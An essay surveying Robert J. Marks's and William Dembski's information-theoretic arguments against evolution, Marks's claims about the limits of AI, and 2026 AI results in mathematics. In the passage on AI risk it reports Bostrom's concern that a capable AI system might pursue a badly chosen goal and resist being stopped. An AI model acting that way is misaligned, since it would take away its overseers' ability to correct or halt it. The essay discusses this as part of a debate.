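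In *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012), the mathematical blogger Dietmar Eben objected to their 2010 claim that if nothing is known about a problem, any search that favours some possibilities will on average do worse than a random one. Eben found this surprising because under the usual no free lunch results, the two kinds of search should do equally well.

An example with two boxes, one of which holds a prize, shows why the remark is misleading even though the theorem is correct. Blind search has a 1/2 chance of success. A search that picks the first box with probability 3/4 gains 0.58 bits if the prize is there and loses 1 bit if it isn't, for an average of −0.21 bits. But its average chance of success is still 1/2, so the lower average logarithm doesn't mean worse average performance.

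### Are all environments equally likely?

Biologists often picture evolution as movement over a "fitness surface". Each possible genome is a point on the surface, its height is how well an organism with that genome survives and reproduces, and neighbouring points differ by one small mutation. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill. How far it can climb depends on whether good genomes lie near other good genomes.

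Häggström wrote before the 2009 paper and was criticising Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, but his main objection also applies to the later work. Averaging over all possible fitness surfaces amounts to giving every genome a random fitness, independent of its neighbours. On such a surface, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Given the human mutation rate, humans would not exist. Real surfaces are clustered, meaning that similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, which lets a step-by-step search succeed.

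Dembski and Marks wrote a response to Häggström in 2007, and he replied, according to *Häggström* (2007), a notice on the blog The Panda's Thumb. The title of his reply, "Uniform distribution is a model assumption", summarizes his position. Dembski and Marks justify the assumption with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, under which a person with no prior knowledge should treat all outcomes as equally probable. The principle is sensible for someone guessing the combination of an unfamiliar lock, but it is much weaker in biology, where we know something about how mutations affect organisms. A lack of knowledge is also not a physical process that could have produced fitness surfaces at random.

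They have another answer, which doesn't depend on what anybody knows. If real surfaces are unusually favourable, they say, that itself needs explaining. In a reply to Felsenstein and English, Ewert argued that a process biased towards producing birds is at least as improbable as the birds, so appealing to the process only replaces one improbable thing to explain with another.

### Does evolution have a target?

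Weasel has a target phrase, but natural selection has no plan to produce a bird or anything else. Organisms that reproduce more leave more descendants. Many people see this difference as the obvious flaw in the lab's argument, and much of the discussion after Dembski's August 2014 talk at the University of Chicago was about whether evolution is a search at all.

Dembski and Marks replied to this kind of objection in a 2010 essay, "Life's Conservation Law", arguing that biological targets exist implicitly in nature even if no one specified them. A researcher can ask how probable a set of outcomes is, such as all the genomes that would make a flying animal, but the answer can be misleading if the researcher chose the set after seeing the result. Any particular hand of 13 cards is extremely improbable, but that doesn't mean the dealer had to search for it.

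In *Dembski's argument in Chicago* (2014), Felsenstein wrote that evolution in such models isn't strictly a search, but that the lab's argument fails even if one treats it as a search. This seems the better approach, since one can still ask, without assuming any target, why evolution has produced so many things that work.

### Can physics supply the information?

Felsenstein argues that fitness surfaces are smooth because, in ordinary physics, influences weaken with distance. A gene active in a growing toenail usually has little effect on one that controls nerve connections in the ear, since the two act in different places and probably at different times. So if two mutations are each harmful, having both is usually worse. On a random surface, every part of the genome would interact strongly with every other part, and a genome with both harmful mutations would be fitter than the original about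 a quarter of the time.

Felsenstein and English added that part of the active information comes from reproduction itself. The lab's set of possible searches includes many that ignore fitness and others that prefer genomes with low fitness. Limiting the set to organisms that reproduce, and whose genes affect how well they do so, excludes these searches. In a simple model, Felsenstein and English showed that the remaining searches do much better than random guessing, even on a very rough fitness surface. A smoother surface improves the odds further.

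Ewert answered that the critics had found no error in the theorems, and that selection, replication and mutation are not enough without a suitable fitness surface. He wrote that the critics had to appeal to "something beyond Darwinism, such as laws or self-organization" to get one. Felsenstein replied that the laws might just be the laws of physics, and the self-organization might just be reproduction.

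Ewert is right that evolution wouldn't work on every imaginable surface. But biologists have never claimed that it would, and they don't have to explain the laws of physics before using them. Felsenstein and English argued that nothing in the theorems shows that physics and reproduction supply too little information for a bird, and on this point they have the better case. They did not calculate whether the information is enough.

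The remaining question is why the universe has laws that let evolution work. As Felsenstein pointed out in 2009, a designer who set up smooth surfaces would be leaving the job to natural selection, which is theistic evolution. Dembski doesn't seem troubled by this. "We're not saying that evolution doesn't happen," he told an interviewer. He has called the work intelligent design's strongest theoretical challenge to Darwinian evolution.

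### Later books and papers

The Dembski, Ewert and Marks paper that prompted this exchange came from *Biological Information: New Perspectives* (2013), the proceedings of a 2011 meeting held at Cornell University. Marks co-edited the volume. Springer announced it but dropped it after scientists complained, and World Scientific published it instead. World Scientific also published *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017), in which Marks, Dembski and Ewert explain the lab's work to a wider audience. They argue that Weasel, Avida and other simulations succeed because their programmers built in knowledge of the problem. Dembski was still defending conservation of information in January 2026, when he applied it to theories of life's origins in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, an episode of the Discovery Institute podcast ID the Future.

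Active information also has a less prominent use as a statistical tool, mainly in the work of Daniel Díaz-Pachón, a biostatistician at the University of Miami. He and colleagues used it to look for clusters in data. If a region makes up 10% of the range but holds 40% of the observations, it scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and may contain a peak. Using an even spread as the baseline is harmless here because the comparison doesn't assume that an even spread produced the data.

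Díaz-Pachón and Marks applied the measure to the Wright–Fisher model, a standard description of how gene variants spread through a population. If one copy of a new variant appears among 10,000 animals, each with two copies of the gene, it has a 1 in 20,000 probability of eventually taking over by chance alone. If the variant gives its carriers a 1% advantage, the probability rises to about 2%, so the active information is about 8.6 bits. Natural selection is the source of the active information in this calculation, which fits the critics' view that the measure doesn't show where the help comes from.

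Marks, Díaz-Pachón and the Swedish statistician Ola Hössjer have since turned to whether the constants of physics are finely tuned for life, which is close to where Felsenstein said the argument would end up. The earlier difficulty applies here too, because the answer depends on which values of the constants one assumes were possible and how probable one assumes each was.

The Wright–Fisher paper appeared in 2020 in *BIO-Complexity*, a small peer-reviewed journal whose editor-in-chief has been Marks since 2015. The journal's stated purpose is to test whether intelligent design is a credible explanation for life. The Biologic Institute, a research group that the Discovery Institute founded and funded, publishes it. The journal also published several of the lab's other papers, including an analysis of a simulation called ev. Publication there is weaker evidence of outside approval than the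 2009 paper's acceptance by an IEEE journal, because Marks runs *BIO-Complexity* and its editors are mostly sympathetic to intelligent design.

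## What is the Bradley Center, and what has Marks argued about AI as its director?

The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence belongs to the Discovery Institute, not to Baylor. The institute announced the centre and named Marks as its director in June 2018, in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI*, which raised the question of whether humans are unique creatures or "meat-clad robots". The centre opened in Seattle on 11 July 2018 and had a second launch at the Dallas Country Club on 9 April 2019. Because it has its own sponsor and website, Marks avoids the trouble he had in 2007.

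Walter Bradley was an engineer and materials scientist who taught at the Colorado School of Mines, Texas A&M and Baylor. He was also an early figure in intelligent design. In *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), he and two co-authors argued that random chemistry could not have produced life. He later worked on technology for poor countries, including a business that turned coconut husks into material for car interiors. He died in July 2025, aged 81.

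### What the centre does

According to *About the Center*, the Walter Bradley Center's mission is to explore the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Its founders therefore treat the difference between people and machines as settled. They may have good arguments for that difference, but the centre's publications are advocacy.

Dembski wrote the main speech for the Seattle launch, and Marks read it out because Dembski could not attend. The speech, *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*, gave the centre practical aims, such as helping people to keep learning and to stay calm around their devices. Dembski also said that AI had produced many programs that each did one narrow job, but had made "zero headway" on a master algorithm that could choose the right method for any problem. He took the no free lunch theorems to show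 that no such universal problem solver can exist.

But because real problems have patterns, the theorems don't rule out a program that is good at most of the problems people care about. They also apply to human brains. Later events have also weakened the claim about headway. When an OpenAI model made a discovery in geometry in 2026, Marks himself found it "even more astonishing" that the company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics.

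Most of the centre's visible work is commentary for a general audience. It runs the website Mind Matters News and a podcast that Marks often hosts, whose guests have included philosophers of mind and an inventor of the touchscreen. Its people speak at COSM, the institute's technology conference. The institute's press has published several of Marks's books, including *Minding the Brain* (2023), a collection on whether the mind is more than the brain, which he edited with Angus Menuge and Brian Krouse. Marks also writes a column for the conservative outlet Newsmax.

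### *Non-Computable You*

Marks made his case at length in *Non-Computable You: What You Do That Artificial Intelligence Never Will* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can only carry out algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures.
2. Some problems provably have no algorithm.
3. Human creativity, understanding and emotion are also beyond any algorithm.
4. So no computer will ever have them, however powerful it becomes.

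Nobody disputes that some problems have no algorithm. Marks's usual example is the halting problem, which is to write a program that can determine whether any other program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If such a program existed, called H, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When D is given its own text, whatever H predicts about D is wrong, so H can't exist.

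A faster computer wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on speed. This is why Marks writes "never" rather than "not yet". In a letter offering lectures to an IEEE society, Marks (2026) compared the limits of AI to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge.

The comparison with trisection fits the halting problem but not creativity. Mathematicians have proved that trisection is impossible, but nobody has proved a similar theorem about creativity, and it is hard to see what one would look like. In the technical sense, a non-computable problem has definite inputs and a right answer for each, and composing a symphony does not. Marks's whole argument depends on his opinion that people can do non-computable things. At the Dallas launch, according to Mind Matters' *Are There Things About Human Beings That You Cannot Write Code For?*, he asked whether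 they can and replied, "the answer, I would say, is yes."

The standard reply goes back to Turing, who pointed out in 1950 that people had proved limits for machines but had only asserted that the human mind was free of them. A limit on algorithms separates people from machines only if people can exceed it, and people can't solve the halting problem either. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which Christian Goldbach proposed in 1742 and which was still open in August 2025. Mathematicians and computers can both tell whether some programs stop, but are stuck on others.

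Penrose tried to show that people do exceed the limit, and Marks says his own arguments echo Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind*. Penrose started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic, if a computer could apply them, leaves some true statement unproved. He argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so mathematical insight must be more than following rules. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody simply sees that a complicated set of rules is consistent. Without that knowledge, a person can establish only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove that too.

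Marks put the claim more cautiously in a conversation with the AI researcher Georgios Mappouras, which Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI* (2025) summarises. Mappouras said that if creativity is algorithmic, machines should achieve it given enough time, and that if it isn't, they never will. Marks linked the second possibility to the halting problem and to Chaitin's number, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. The number is well defined, but no program can work out all its digits. Put this way, the argument is sound, but it doesn't settle whether creativity is algorithmic.

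Marks relies more on philosophy in his arguments about understanding and emotion. He uses John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man gives good answers but understands nothing, and Marks holds that the same is true of a computer. On feelings, he argues that nobody could explain the experience of biting an orange to a man born without taste or smell, so nobody could write it as code either.

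Many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion, but even if it is right, it concerns what goes on inside a machine, not what the machine can do. A computer might outperform every human scientist and still understand nothing in Searle's sense, so no result in mathematics could refute Marks's claims about understanding or emotion. People judge creativity largely by its products, however, and at Dallas Marks called it the "most testable" of the abilities he considers non-computable.

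### How would anyone know that a machine was creative?

In *Artificial Intelligence Is No More Creative Than a Pencil*, an excerpt from the book, Marks (2022) wrote, "Properly defined, AI is no more creative than a pencil." His definition of creativity comes from the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord, who proposed the Lovelace test. Ada Lovelace, often called the first programmer, wrote in 1843 that a computing machine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Under Bringsjord's test, a program is creative if it produces something that its programmer did not intend and cannot explain.

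This works tolerably for a program written line by line but badly for a neural network, whose designers write the training procedure and often can't explain a particular output. Read literally, the test is too easy for such a network. Marks avoids this problem by saying that surprise isn't enough, since a program can surprise its maker merely by being complicated. Mappouras raised the opposite problem with him. If designers set out to build a creative machine and succeed, its creativity is what they intended, so the machine fails the test. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because researchers would have to check everything in the model's training data to show that an idea was new.

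A writer on the centre's own site, Mind Matters, proposed a clearer test in *Is AI Truly Creative?* (August 2025). It isn't certain that the writer was Marks. To pass this "undeniable final test", an AI working without human guidance would have to solve an open mathematical problem that had resisted extensive human effort. The writer named four famous candidates, including Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and said that once an AI passed, sceptics would have to acknowledge its creativity.

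### Killer robots and other risks

In the 2026 letter, Marks called AI "incredible" and expected it to change "the way we do everything". But he doubts that it could turn on people of its own accord, and he explained his scepticism about "independently nefarious" AI on a Fox News podcast, *The Potential, The Limitations, And The Risks Of AI*. Mind Matters has published the similar view that faulty programming caused the disaster in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, rather than a computer deciding to take over.

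Marks thinks the dangers of AI come from the people who design and use it. Samuel Haug, Marks and Dembski expressed this mathematically in "Exponential Contingency Explosion", a 2022 paper in an IEEE journal. As a system gets more complex, the number of situations it may have to handle grows exponentially. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and 30 make over a billion. That is too many to test one by one, and the system may fail badly in some of the untested ones.

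This is a real engineering problem, but it doesn't settle the argument about takeover. Nick Bostrom, whom Dembski named in 2018 as an opponent, worries that a very capable system, even without malice or feelings, might pursue a badly chosen goal and resist anyone who tried to stop it. One could call that faulty programming too. The disagreement is over how capable such a system could become, and on that question Marks relies on the limits he argues for in *Non-Computable You*.

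Marks also wants the United States to build weapons that use AI. In *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020), he argues that better technology wins wars and deters attackers, and that hostile countries will develop these weapons whether or not the United States does. According to his letter, he gave briefings on AI and electronic warfare in Washington in March 2020 at the offices of Senators John Cornyn and Ted Cruz, the White House and two think tanks.

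The International Committee of the Red Cross took a different view in 2021. It called on governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, along with any designed to attack people, and to restrict the rest. Its main concern is that once someone activates such a weapon, sensors and software determine whom or what it strikes, and the user may not know exactly when or where. The Red Cross thinks people should not leave decisions about life and death to a machine.

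Marks's own views about AI lend some support to this objection. If a machine understands nothing, it doesn't understand that a soldier is surrendering, and if complex systems meet more situations than anyone can test, some failures may not appear until the weapons are used in battle. He can reply that commanders remain responsible for weapons they choose to use, and that an army without them might lose to one that has them. That is a reason to think carefully about a ban that only some countries would obey, but it doesn't make the weapons more reliable.

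In his Newsmax column *No to an AI President*, Marks (2024) rejected a suggestion in Forbes that it might be time to put an AI in the White House.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks on The Laura Ingraham Show* reports a 2023 interview in which Marks offered a "prophecy" that people would recognise the limits of AI within ten to twenty years. He thought they had already begun to do so with chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the letter of 11 January 2026, he still maintained that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding".

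Four months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had made a breakthrough on the unit distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The problem is to place a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Three points in an equilateral triangle give three pairs, and four points in a rhombus made of two such triangles give five. Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs were possible for large numbers of points, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called this a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026).

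Marks responded the same month in the Mind Matters article *What AI Has and Hasn't Solved Recently in Math* (2026). He called the result "jaw-dropping" but made two corrections. One was that the problem remained unsolved, since nobody had shown that the new arrangements were the best possible. The general problem does remain unsolved, but the model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and mathematicians count a disproof as settling a conjecture. The August 2025 article had itself celebrated a 17-year-old, Hannah Cairo, for disproving a conjecture.

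Marks also said OpenAI was wrong to call this the first prominent open problem that AI had solved autonomously. He pointed out that AI tools had helped to solve about 100 Erdős problems since October 2025, some of them more or less on their own. But OpenAI had claimed a first only for a *prominent* problem, and the mathematician Terence Tao had described the earlier ones as the "lowest hanging fruit". If Marks is right that AI solved some of those with little help, they are also evidence that it can solve open problems autonomously.

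His main point, which used a term Dembski had suggested to him, was that "horizontal" innovation combines existing ideas while "vertical" innovation needs a flash of genius. Marks called the OpenAI result horizontal because the model had applied tools from another part of mathematics to a geometry problem. His examples of vertical innovation were Newton's calculus, relativity, John von Neumann's game theory and Claude Shannon's information theory. He admitted that the boundary can be fuzzy and said he would concede the point if AI had the equivalent of a true flash of genius, but he saw no evidence of one so far.

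Marks had made a similar argument about AI and the shoulders of giants a year earlier, on a podcast that Mind Matters (2025) summarised, so he did not invent this distinction to explain away the OpenAI result. But it is a poor way to separate people from machines. Hardly any human mathematician has founded a field like calculus, and Marks would presumably not say that the others lack creativity. His vertical examples also drew on existing ideas. Shannon, for example, began his paper by citing work by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, on Schneier on Security, argues that recognising an unexpected connection between subjects is itself a form of creativity. An expert in algebraic number theory could probably have found the counterexample, but had no reason to look for it.

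The unit distance result appears to pass the test in the August 2025 article. The problem was old, people had worked hard on it, and the model needed no human guidance. Other results followed quickly. In July, Fortune (2026) covered an AI solution to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the process it improved a longstanding result on a related question.

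Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, one of the four problems listed in the August 2025 article, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

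This was not a proof "without human assistance", though. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) stressed that Alpöge had guided the work extensively over months, and thought current AI could not have managed alone. So the more famous result is weaker evidence about unaided creativity than the unit distance result.

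The proof also bears on how Marks uses the halting problem. Mathematicians have long known how to write a program that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so Alpöge and Claude have shown that this program runs forever. Their result doesn't contradict Turing, who ruled out a single method that works for every program, but it illustrates how little his theorem tells us about which particular problems a computer can help to solve.

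Some people have responded to the proof by asking more of AI. Häggström (2026), the critic of Dembski's use of the no free lunch theorems, describes an example in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. Within a week of the news, a fellow researcher told him that AI still lacked real creativity because it had never *posed* a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström called this moving the goalposts.

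Marks does not seem to have published a response to the Riemann proof by early December 2026, but he recorded six podcast episodes with Donald Wunsch, an engineer and his co-author on a 1992 paper. According to Mind Matters, Wunsch argued that artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad abilities of a person, is very unlikely to arrive by 2030, and that the risks of present-day AI deserve more attention. Wunsch's forecast about 2030 could prove wrong within a few years, whereas Marks's "never" has no deadline. Marks has also not said how anyone would recognise a flash of genius in a machine.
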